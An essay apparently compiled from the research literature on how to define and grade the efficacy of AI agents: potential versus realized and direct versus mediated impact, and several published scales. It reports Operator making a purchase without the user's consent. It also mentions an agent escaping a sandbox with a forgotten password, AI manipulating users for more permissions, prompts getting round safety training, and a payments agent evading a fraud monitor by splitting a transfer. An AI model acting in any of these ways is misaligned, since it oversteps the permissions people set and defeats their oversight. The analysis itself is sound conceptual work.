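# Defining the efficacy of AI agents: potential or realized impact, direct or mediated impact

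## What efficacy means when AI agents are described

The efficacy of an AI agent is its power to affect its environment. Researchers use it as one of several dimensions for comparing agents, alongside properties such as autonomy and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. They broadly agree that efficacy comes in degrees and matters for safety, but they disagree about whether it is what an agent could bring about or what it has brought about. They also disagree about how to count effects that occur only because a person read the agent's output and acted on it. Some accounts give these effects less weight, and at least one gives them none.

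### From language model to agent

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion to the 1970s, when computer scientists took up the term, and finds that it persists among the companies that sell agents today. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use.

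The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition that is adequate for most purposes. It defines an agent as an AI system that handles complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. The clause about oversight matters here because it makes limited human involvement part of the definition of an agent, before any question of efficacy arises.

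A language model by itself only turns text into text. If a user asks it to move a meeting, it can write an email proposing a new time, but someone has to send it. Developers turn the model into an agent with scaffolding, which is ordinary software that surrounds the model and connects it to tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search or a command that sends email. The scaffolding gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model may then write a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an address and a message for the email tool. The scaffolding runs the function and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model produces either another call or a final answer. The model still produces only text, but some of that text now causes other software to act.

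*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting models to outside software. It sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which modify something outside the model, such as a file or the course of a drone. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, measured by downloads. The download data don't show whether agents called the tools, so the increase is better evidence of what agents have become able to do than of what they have done.

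### Environment, affordances and action space

An agent's environment is whatever it can observe or change, such as a game, a file system, a market or a street. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) extends "environment" to abstract settings such as a space of mathematical theorems. Efficacy is always relative to an environment. For example, a program may have full control over a board game but be unable to affect anything else.

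An affordance is a resource or opportunity that lets a system affect the world, such as an email account. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which govern how a system may use them. An agent might have an email account with permission to draft messages but not to send them. Instructions are a weaker restraint than permissions. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, just to find the cheapest option. Operator was able to make purchases, and it made one without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible steps.

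An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, supplies a browser tool and login details, or allows it to run code with the right access tokens. Action spaces differ in flexibility as well as size. Bent contrasts a factory robot that follows set routines with a delivery robot that chooses among actions according to circumstances, and ranks systems that combine tools in new ways for unfamiliar problems above both. Control of a mouse enlarges an action space far more than a tool for one task does, because it lets the agent do much of what people do at a computer.

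Efficacy therefore belongs to a system as someone has set it up, not to the model inside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that agents built on the same model may differ greatly depending on where people deploy them and which tools they attach.

### People in the loop and on the loop

In the usual sense, recorded by Bengio and colleagues, a human in the loop reviews and approves actions before a system executes them. A human on the loop can step in while supervising a system that acts by itself. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) turn this distinction into a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person could still prevent, change or override it.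 Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

An older scale for grading automation shows why the test is useful. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator is away, the computer does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

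The same person can be a gate for one decision and a switch for another. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs human confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic unless someone overrides it. A mandatory sign-off still counts as a gate under their definition even when it has become purely routine, because the output cannot take effect without it.

Describing a system as having "a human in the loop" is not very informative unless the description specifies which output the person controls. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists people who set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream of activity or inspect the finished work, and notes that each of them sees different information. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong figure in a later tool call. If the agent asks for approval only after doing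 something irreversible, the person learns of the action but has no control over it.

### Why researchers compare agents on several dimensions

Ranking AI agents on a single scale from less to more agentic is not very useful, because systems that share the label often differ in kind. Lassiter and Bent point out that people apply it to a system that calls tools, to one that pursues a multi-step objective independently and to one that adapts its behavior over time, though each needs a different evaluation. A robotaxi also differs in kind from a chatbot, because it drives without supervision but can do little else, while the chatbot can discuss almost any subject but does nothing until somebody writes to it.

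*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes a system's agency along five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on some and below it on others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions. Both accounts include efficacy, a term for which Dung cites earlier work by Chan and colleagues. Lassiter and Bent cover much the same ground under "environmental interaction", which includes perceiving and understanding an environment as well as changing it.

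Treating efficacy as a separate dimension distinguishes an agent's causal power from its skill and independence. A program can play a game brilliantly and without supervision, yet change nothing outside the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The two might reason equally well about the same patient, but a regulator would still want to distinguish them because a physician can catch the first system's mistakes before they hurt anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore treat efficacy as a rough proxy for how much an agent can do in domains that matter, and so for the risk it introduces.

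The definition of efficacy changes easily when papers restate it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, which allows for effects that occur through people. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), which adopts their four dimensions, restates efficacy as an agent's ability to "directly interact" with its environment. On a strict reading, "directly" excludes the system that suggests diagnoses.

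### Two questions, four combinations

Potential impact means the effects an agent could cause under stated conditions, whether or not it ever does. A claim about potential impact has to include those conditions because the assumed tools, permissions and users largely determine which effects are possible. Realized impact means the effects an agent has caused over a stated period, compared with what would have happened without it. A coding agent that deletes a live database has realized impact even if no one intended the deletion. An agent that advises a client to sell has no realized impact if the client had already decided to sell. Expected impact weights each possible effect by how likely it is to occur.

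In clinical research, "efficacy" means a treatment's results under ideal conditions ("can it work?") and "effectiveness" means its results in ordinary care ("does it work in practice?"), as *Tempering implementation optimism* explains. Readers who know the medical usage will therefore associate "efficacy" with potential impact.

An AI agent's impact is direct if it follows from the agent's output with no human decision or action in between, and mediated if it occurs because a person acts on the output. In Baum and Laux's terms, an output that has to pass a human gate can have only mediated impact, whereas under a human switch the impact is direct as long as nobody intervenes.

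An AI agent's impact can be potential or realized, and either kind can be direct or mediated. Suppose a brokerage installs two AI systems on a Sunday, when the market is closed. One executes trades by itself, and the other only recommends trades to clients.

| | Direct impact | Mediated impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential impact** | On Sunday the executing system has authority to trade $10 million of shares once the market opens. | On Sunday the recommending system has clients who would trade $10 million of shares if they all followed its advice. |
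| **Realized impact** | By Friday the executing system has made $2 million of trades that nobody would otherwise have made. | By Friday clients have made $3 million of trades on the recommending system's advice that they would not otherwise have made. |

The cells are ways of measuring efficacy, and a single system can have a value in every cell. On Sunday, the two systems are equal if mediated effects count, but only the executing system has any efficacy if they don't. By Friday, the recommending system is ahead, but only if the clients' actions count.

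### Systems that serve as test cases

Seven systems, some of them real products and some schematic, are useful for testing definitions of efficacy because the definitions disagree about them.

- A Go program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, plays the board game Go and can affect only the course of the game.
- A chatbot without tools, such as ChatGPT-3.5 in its stand-alone form, answers in text and leaves any further step to the reader.
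- A financial adviser that recommends trades sends suggestions to clients, who decide whether to place the orders.
- A financial adviser that executes trades places the orders itself.
- A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edits files and runs commands, and its user can set it to take many steps from a single prompt.
- A robotaxi fleet, such as Waymo's, carries passengers on public streets with no human at the wheel, while remote staff monitor the cars and can help in unusual situations.
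- A strong model in a closed test environment works inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions (on internet access or file permissions, for example) that limits its direct effect on the outside world however capable it is.

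## Three published accounts and how they rank the same systems

Dung treats efficacy as a dimension of agency, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, but the two scales rank a game-playing program and a chatbot in opposite orders. Both develop, in different ways, an idea that appeared in 2023 under another name.

### From directness of impact to efficacy

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) aims to anticipate harms from machine learning systems that their developers do not fully control. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that tend to increase it: underspecification (the system receives a goal without instructions for reaching it), goal-directedness, long-term planning and directness of impact. Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's "actions affect the world without mediation or intervention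 by a human".

Directness describes how an effect comes about, not how large it is. A program that switches on a lamp by itself has very direct impact, while a program whose advice persuades a government to close a border has hardly any direct impact. Chan and colleagues propose no levels or unit of measurement, but they illustrate increasing agency with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type queries, open papers and compile notes, whereas a more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and reading itself. Somebody still has to read the finished review before it changes anything else.

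Chan and colleagues also hint that agency depends partly on how far a system's effects reach. They observe that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but they distinguish the two because of factory robots, which are highly autonomous and yet, in their view, lack agency because their actions affect only the product on the line. The definition of directness doesn't mention reach, and by that definition alone, a welding robot's impact is as direct as possible.

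Dung keeps the condition that no human intervenes but renames the characteristic efficacy. Dung defines an efficacious being as one that pursues its goals in ways that change the world "without someone else's mediation or intervention". This is slightly broader than the original definition, because "someone else" need not be human, and slightly narrower, because the behavior has to serve a goal. A robot that moved at random might knock over every chair in a room, but Dung would not call it efficacious because, in Dung's account, a system without goals is not an agent.

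Dung also adds grades, which depend on how far another being has to take part in controlling the environment:

- A system lacks even minimal efficacy if a human is fully in the loop, so that the system only presents information and the human acts on it.
- A system has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment itself while a human supervises, corrects and assists it.
- A system has high efficacy if it acts directly and successfully on the physical world, with no human assistance or monitoring.

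Dung places language models without tools below the minimum. Video game AI gets a low grade because it acts on its environment, but only a virtual one. Animals score high, as would robots that could reach their goals in the physical world without help.

The grades combine two variables, supervision and physicality, that can vary independently. Dung grades a video game character low because its world is virtual, even though it may run with nobody watching it. A Waymo car drives on a real street, but remote staff monitor it, so a strict reading of "monitoring" would give it the same grade as the game character. Dung does not discuss robotaxis and might well regard light monitoring as compatible with high efficacy. Still, the scale has no grade between low and high, where much of what people now build would fall.

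Dung wants an account that covers people and animals as well as machines, and accepts an uncomfortable result for patients with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, which they use to communicate. These patients are agents who score high on every other dimension, but on Dung's account they lack efficacy. People with paraplegia have efficacy because they can affect their surroundings directly in many ways. The case does not arise for Chan and colleagues because they apply their characteristics only to algorithmic systems.

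The patient is a good test of any definition that counts only direct impact because, like an unaided language model, the patient produces signals that have no effect until someone else reads them. Suppose the patient spells out an instruction to sell a house and a relative carries it out. Most people would say that the patient had sold the house. If they are right, Dung's definition leaves out much of a person's power to affect the world.

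The patient's loss of efficacy seems real, because the relative could refuse, misread the letters or be out of the room. An account with five dimensions can record this dependence without implying anything about the patient's intelligence or capacity to plan. But efficacy then measures independence from other people, so a patient whose family carries out every instruction scores the same as one whom everybody ignores. Efficacy also depends on equipment. If the patient gets an eye-tracking computer and can transfer money with it, efficacy rises although the patient's own abilities have not changed. Giving a language model tools raises its efficacy in the same way.

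### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from seven computer science definitions of an agent and find some form of efficacy in all of them. They define efficacy as the "ability to perceive and causally impact" an environment. In their account, it depends on the agent's capability within the environment, meaning how much control it can exercise over outcomes there, and on how consequential the environment is for human life and well-being.

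They divide capability into four levels. An observation-only agent cannot change its environment. An agent with minor impact can take only a few actions or weak ones, and its effects are typically local and temporary. They call this level "constrained" in the matrix. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes across several parameters or systems. An agent with comprehensive impact can reshape its environment across multiple dimensions and has close to full control of it.

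The scheme sorts environments into three kinds according to whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and what they mean for others. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent can influence the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs, make decisions or act. In a physical environment, the agent handles material things without human mediation, and nobody can simply reset the results. The scheme has no category for an agent that changes real software directly, such as one that deletes a company's database.

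Combining the two factors gives six levels of efficacy, from E.0 to E.5:

| Degree of impact | Physical environment | Mediated environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained | E.3 | E.2 | E.1 |
| Intermediate | E.4 | E.3 | E.2 |
| Comprehensive | E.5 | E.4 | E.3 |

In every row of the matrix except the top one, the level is the sum of two numbers minus 1. The first number is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and the second is 1, 2 or 3 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Moving up one step in either impact or environment therefore raises the level by one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, for example, that constrained impact in a physical environment equals intermediate impact in a mediated one, since both are E.3. Multiplying the numbers would instead give 3 and 4.

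They do not defend this exchange rate. They describe the levels as heuristics and say that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added as dimensions. The omission of scale is significant for chatbots because the matrix does not distinguish a chatbot that advises one user from one that advises millions, unless the number of users affects the choice of row.

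In the matrix, a mediated agent scores only one step lower than it would if it acted physically. If the matrix applied to people, the locked-in patient would belong in the mediated column. With carers who carried out every instruction, the patient could score as high as E.4, the level Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give to a Waymo car.

They score four systems. Dung grades only general types of system, so every entry in the last column below, except the one for ChatGPT-3.5, applies Dung's wording to a system that Dung did not grade.

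| System | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's score | Their reason | Grade on Dung's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | E.1 | It acts only within a simulated game and its rules | Low, by analogy with video game AI |
| ChatGPT-3.5, stand-alone | E.2 | It can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online by itself | Lacks minimal efficacy |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | E.3 | It acts mainly through people but can also operate other software | Low, when it acts under supervision |
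| Waymo car | E.4 | It acts physically, with effects on traffic that are hard or impossible to reverse | High, or low if remote monitoring counts |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not always state where a system's score places it in the matrix. ChatGPT-3.5 operates in a mediated environment, where its score of E.2 corresponds to the constrained row, even though they describe its efficacy as "intermediate". Waymo's score of E.4 places it in the intermediate row of the physical column.

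### Why the game program and the chatbot change places

Dung ranks video game AI above an unaided language model because the game AI changes its environment itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank AlphaGo below ChatGPT-3.5 because a game of Go matters less to people than what they think and decide. AlphaGo is not a video game character, but it is comparable here because both act in a virtual world and neither can change anything outside it.

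Both accounts give their highest scores to systems that act on the physical world without human help. They differ on whether having to work through people or being confined to a simulation lowers an agent's score more. On Dung's scale, a system that works only through people gets the lowest score, so a language model would stay there however much it influenced its readers. In the matrix, a system confined to a simulation ranks one step below one that works through people.

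The disagreement affects comparisons of overall agency. For Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dung ranks video game AI above ChatGPT on autonomy because ChatGPT does nothing until somebody prompts it. If game AI also ranks higher on efficacy, it may have more agency overall, depending on the other three dimensions. If ChatGPT ranks higher on efficacy, neither system can have more agency overall, whatever the remaining scores are.

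The published reversal depends on AlphaGo's score of E.1 (constrained impact) in the matrix, which is open to question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that AlphaGo shows "complete mastery" within its limited domain. If complete mastery amounts to comprehensive impact, AlphaGo would score E.3, above ChatGPT-3.5 and level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. If it amounts to intermediate impact, AlphaGo would tie with ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2.

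The case for rating AlphaGo E.1 rests on the description of the constrained row. AlphaGo has one kind of action, placing a stone, and its effects disappear when the next game begins. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that AlphaGo cannot modify the rules or structure of its environment. This argument is weaker, because a Waymo car cannot modify traffic law either, yet its score implies intermediate impact.

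The case for E.3 rests on the definition of capability as control over outcomes. The outcome of a game of Go is who wins, and a program that has mastered the game largely determines that. Go's small importance has already lowered AlphaGo's score by placing it in the simulated column, so using it again to choose the row would count it twice. Although E.1 fits the description of the row, E.3 avoids this double counting and fits the definition of what the rows are supposed to measure. That makes E.3 somewhat more faithful to the design of the matrix, though it has the odd result that a perfect Go player is as efficacious as a language model that can operate a browser.

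Moving AlphaGo to E.3 would remove this reversal, but the two accounts would still disagree. When two agents have the same degree of control, the matrix ranks one that works through people above one that acts in a simulation, while Dung ranks it below.

### Ability to affect and actual effects

Neither account is entirely clear about whether a score describes what a system could do or what it has done. Dung's definition requires that a being's behavior "affects the world", but the summary table lists an "ability to affect the world". A capable robot locked in a storeroom may have that ability without affecting anything outside the room.

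The difference matters more given Dung's remarks on measurement. Dung treats efficacy as something that typically shows in overt behavior, so that an observer can tell how far a system depends on others to affect the world. This works for a system in regular use, but watching the robot in the storeroom would reveal very little about what it could do elsewhere. Dung makes an exception for AI systems that deceive their observers, which makes sense only if efficacy is an ability that behavior can fail to reveal.

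Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording shifts from potential to realized impact within a single row of their table of impact levels. An agent with intermediate impact "can create substantial and enduring change", but it reaches that level when its actions "produce noticeable and persistent changes". They also write that the matrix combines its two factors "in expectation", which suggests expected impact.

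A charitable reader could attribute much of this to English grammar. The present tense often describes a disposition, as when a doctor says that a drug lowers blood pressure, which is true even of pills nobody has taken. Read this way, "affects" and "produce" describe what a system does when it acts, and both accounts are about potential impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give this reading good support by describing the values in the matrix as levels of potential impact and saying that their judgments apply only in advance.

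They also suggest measuring an agent's control by its empowerment, a quantity from earlier work by Klyubin and colleagues that captures an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions, whether or not it uses that capacity. Their version of the measure runs from 0 to 1. Values above 0 and below 0.33 count as constrained impact, values from 0.33 to 0.67 as intermediate impact, and higher values as comprehensive impact.

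The same ambiguity appears in the scores for real systems. ChatGPT-3.5 gets its level partly for the *ability* to influence human thinking, while Waymo gets its level for the changes it creates in traffic. On the day before a robotaxi company opens to the public, its cars, parked and ready, would be at E.4 if ability determines the score, but at E.0 if actual changes in traffic do. This difference doesn't show in the published scores because all four systems were already in use or had been.

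### Later versions and uses in 2026

A version of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report. This version covers the same four systems and again combines degree of impact with type of environment. 凤凰网 describes efficacy as how much actual impact an agent's actions *can* cause, which conflates potential and realized impact. The report also suggests that intermediate control of a physical environment may equal high control of a simulated one, whereas the 2025 matrix gives E.4 for intermediate physical impact and at most E.3 for anything in a simulation. Measuring efficacy as empowerment and testing whether the levels are fine enough remain tasks for future research.

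Other researchers have adopted the terms more readily than the levels. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses Dung's agency profile, which includes efficacy as a dimension, to explain what is distinctive about artificial agency. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* restates efficacy as direct interaction and also associates it with "the ability to remove humans from the loop", which is close to directness of impact.

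Some researchers measure related properties instead of efficacy. Stein contrasts language models that inform people about investment strategies with agents that execute the trades. Efficacy usually marks this distinction, but Stein describes agents by their autonomy, goal complexity and action space. An action space reflects only potential impact, since it includes actions the agent never takes.

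Lassiter and Bent assess environmental interaction through measures of skill and reliability, such as navigation, tool use and robustness. In one index they report, an agent gains 1 point for using a tool optimally, loses 1 for misusing a tool and loses half a point for ignoring a better one, and the total is divided by the number of opportunities. The index is informative about competence but cannot substitute for a measure of efficacy, because an agent that always chose correctly between two harmless tools would score as well as one that made flawless transfers from a bank account.

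The choice of definition can also affect an experiment's design. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent. Its scenarios vary the AI's autonomy but hold its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant.

Whether experimenters can change a system's autonomy without changing its efficacy depends on what they mean by efficacy. Chan and colleagues treat autonomy and directness of impact as closely related, so a large change in one will usually change the other. On Dung's scale, removing the supervisor from a robot that works in the physical world raises its efficacy from low to high. In the matrix, the robot's level stays the same, because supervision doesn't affect its row or column. But if the person removed had to carry out or approve each action, the robot moves from the mediated column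 to the physical one, and its efficacy rises by a level along with its autonomy.

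## Efficacy as what an agent could do

Most published definitions of efficacy refer to an ability, so it is natural to make them precise by defining efficacy as potential impact. A claim about potential impact is true or false only if it specifies a system, an effect and a set of conditions.

An agent with an administrator's login could delete a company's customer database, but the same agent with a login that only lets it read the database could not. If the agent has a read-only login but could talk an employee into upgrading it, people will disagree about whether it could delete the database, even when they agree on every fact about the agent.

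Ordinary dispositions also depend on conditions. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, observes that fragility is relative to temperature, although people usually assume the everyday temperatures at which they handle things. AI agents have no such default conditions, because their tools and permissions can change from week to week.

### Three readings of "could"

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separate three sets of things a system could do:

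- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it is.

A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual or reachable capability until someone loads it. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capability with GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do so by browsing to an online calculator.

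Giving a system more tools increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. Training a language model on a fixed body of text may greatly increase its absolute capabilities, while all it can do in that context is still to predict the next piece of text. Sharkey and colleagues also count the number of people a system interacts with as one of its affordances, so a public release increases what the system can do even if nobody changes the model.

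These are sets of behaviors, whereas efficacy concerns effects. To determine what effects the behaviors can have, the conditions have to describe the environment as well as the system. For example, an agent that can send an email can cause a payment only if the recipient reads the email and has money to send.

The table below shows one coding model in four situations. Its absolute capabilities are the same in all four. They include running the company's payroll, which it would do competently if someone gave it the software and a login.

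| Situation | What it could do with its present tools and permissions | What it could do after acquiring more |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on a disk, not running | Nothing | Nothing |
| Running in a sandbox with a folder of files | Edit the files and run programs inside the sandbox | The same |
| Running in the same sandbox, where someone has left a working password for the company's mail server | Edit the files and run programs inside the sandbox | Also send email in the company's name |
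| Running on an employee's laptop with a browser and an email account | Edit files, use websites and send email | Also use any account it could open and any access that people would grant on request |

The two sandboxes differ only by a forgotten password. An auditor who compared their lists of tools would rate them equal, and only the reachable reading distinguishes them. Stix and colleagues address the same gap when they warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances or permissions. In their view, society becomes vulnerable to losing control of AI once systems have enough access to cause that loss or *could independently acquire* that access.

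The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is blurry. If GPT-4 already has a browser, the online calculator could equally count as available to it now. Sharkey and colleagues place the addition among its reachable capabilities because the system has to navigate to the calculator first, but by that standard most of what agents do in several steps would be merely reachable. A more practical rule, because an administrator can check it, would count anything that existing permissions allow as contextual, however many steps it takes, and anything that requires access the agent hasn't been given as reachable.

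Efficacy is a property of a system as someone has set it up, so the contextual reading fits it best in everyday use. The reachable reading is better for safety, because an agent that finds a password in its sandbox could use it to get out. Absolute capability measures the model's skill more than its causal power.

### Succeeding if it tried

Even in fixed conditions, we still need a criterion for when a system counts as able to do something. One success is too little evidence, since a program that outputs random words will occasionally produce a correct answer. One failure is also not enough to show inability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

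Trying is a technical term here and implies no inner effort. A model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at that task. In Harding and Sharadin's behavioral test, the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer for 24 and 34, and the same answer if the question uses the word "plus" instead of a symbol. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything will also get the original sum right, but it fails the test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers.

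Their full definition requires the model to succeed reliably when it tries, under at least one set of background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. To apply the definition, an evaluator runs many versions of a task under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs in which the model was not trying, and checks how often the rest succeed.

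Discarding outputs can change the result considerably. If a payments agent receives 200 invoices, declines to process 40 and pays 152 of the other 160 correctly, its raw success rate is 76%, but its success rate on the invoices it attempts is 95%. The lower figure combines its ability to pay invoices with its tendency to attempt them, and potential impact depends only on the ability.

The same distinction applies to safety training. Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model tries to carry out such requests, and has little effect on whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that the training changes the model relatively little, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it and that suitable prompts get around it. If they are right, a model that refuses to write malware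 has nearly the same potential impact as one that agrees, at least where users can vary the prompt freely.

### Blocked agents and abilities that disappear

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A good batter has the general ability to hit a home run, but may lack the specific ability to hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin's definition is about general ability, because success in any suitable conditions is enough. To assess a model in a particular product, they hold fixed whatever the user cannot change and vary only the rest, which is often just the prompt. This tests for a specific ability, which corresponds roughly to contextual capability.

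The distinction between general and specific ability helps describe a system that an obstacle prevents from acting. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before anyone sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific ability while the filter is in place. Philosophers call this kind of obstacle a mask, and their stock example is a vase in bubble wrap, which is still fragile even though dropping it would not break it. Similarly, a strong model in a closed test environment has close to zero specific power over the outside world, but its general ability indicates how much that power would grow if the environment failed to contain it.

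A harder case is an ability that disappears at the moment of use. The philosopher C. B. Martin's 1994 article "Dispositions and Conditionals" introduced the standard example, a device called an electro-fink that can cut the current to a live wire whenever something is about to touch it. The wire is live, but it would never shock anyone. Such cases, now called finks, are a problem for defining a disposition by what would happen in a test, because the test itself removes the disposition.

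AI agents can have finks too. Suppose a bank gives an agent permission to make payments, but a fraud monitor revokes the permission as soon as the agent starts a transfer of more than $10,000. A list of the agent's permissions would suggest that it can make large transfers, while the conditional account implies that it cannot, because it would fail if it tried. The conditional account gives the better answer for efficacy, because efficacy concerns effects and no large transfer would go through.

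That answer holds only while the monitor works, so the stated conditions should include the monitor. If it works only some of the time, one can treat it the way Dowding treats a divine agent who sometimes intervenes. One either finds out when the intervention happens or treats it as random and gives it a probability.

The payments agent also shows why the word "tried" needs care. Harding and Sharadin discuss a dancer who can dance, but who gets nervous and flails about whenever she tries to. To handle such cases, they borrow a test from earlier work on human abilities, which asks whether the dancer has *some other* action available that would typically result in her dancing if she tried it. She might dance well by trying to follow her partner. Similarly, the agent cannot move $18,000 by trying to make one large transfer, but it can by making two transfers of $9,000. An evaluator who tested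 only the single transfer would wrongly conclude that the monitor had removed the agent's ability to move $18,000.

A different difficulty arises if training works perfectly, so that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say that the model is unable to produce it, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Under this definition, the perfectly trained model is unable to produce hate speech, which is a sensible result, but ability now depends partly on likelihood, which potential impact was supposed to leave out.

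### Power, its use and its resources

The main argument for defining efficacy as potential impact comes from the philosophy of power. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political philosopher Peter Morriss warned against two ways of reducing power to something easier to observe. The exercise fallacy equates a power with its use, and the vehicle fallacy equates it with the resources that make it possible. In an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, whisky has the power to intoxicate. Somebody getting drunk is the exercise of that power, and the alcohol is its vehicle. Whisky in a sealed bottle has this power even though it has made nobody drunk.

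If efficacy is a power, it is an agent's potential impact, meaning what the agent is able to do. An agent has this capacity even while idle, so it is distinct from the effects the agent has had. It is also distinct from the agent's tools, because two agents with identical tools may differ greatly in what they can do with them.

Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. Roughly, ability is what someone could do given the opportunity, and ableness is what they can do with the opportunities they actually have. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness. This distinction parallels the one between general and specific abilities, and it suggests that power in the ordinary sense already depends on circumstances.

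Measuring an agent's efficacy by counting its tools risks the vehicle fallacy. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework for governing agents that lists kinds of action, such as executing business transactions or managing files, rather than tools. The paper explains that many tools do nearly the same thing, such as the various web search services, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent do many different things. An agent with four search tools therefore has more tools than an agent with one GitHub connection, but much less power to change anything.

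Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that a new tool or data source increases what they call agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. By that standard, a fifth search tool usually adds nothing, while the first tool that can write to a database may add a great deal.

Counting permissions has the same weakness, since an agent may have permission to do things it lacks the skill to do. Counting only the permissions an agent has *used* leads to the exercise fallacy instead, because an agent that deleted no files in a year may still have been able to delete them. An administrator who relied on usage logs would treat an agent with unused deletion rights as though it had none.

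Dowding argues that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally, since the power of a sum of money, for example, depends on how much everyone else has. By the same reasoning, $10 million in an agent's trading account gives it more power in a thinly traded stock than in a large currency market, and a tool for breaking into computers is of little use against machines with no exploitable flaws. An inventory of tools that also described the agent's skill, its surroundings and the defenses it faced would avoid Morriss's criticism, but it would then amount to a description of potential impact and its conditions.

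Morriss's argument shows that realized impact does not measure power, but it doesn't follow that researchers should measure power. Someone who wants to know what agents have done to the labor market can count the agents' effects without committing a fallacy, provided they do not present the count as a measure of what agents can do.

### Objections to the definition

If any hypothetical tool is allowed, potential impact has no limit. For example, if a switch shut down a power station when it received the word "go", any model that can write "go" would be capable, in the absolute sense, of shutting down the power station, and so would a program a few lines long. Taken literally, the absolute reading gives almost every system the same enormous potential, so it can't be used to rank them.

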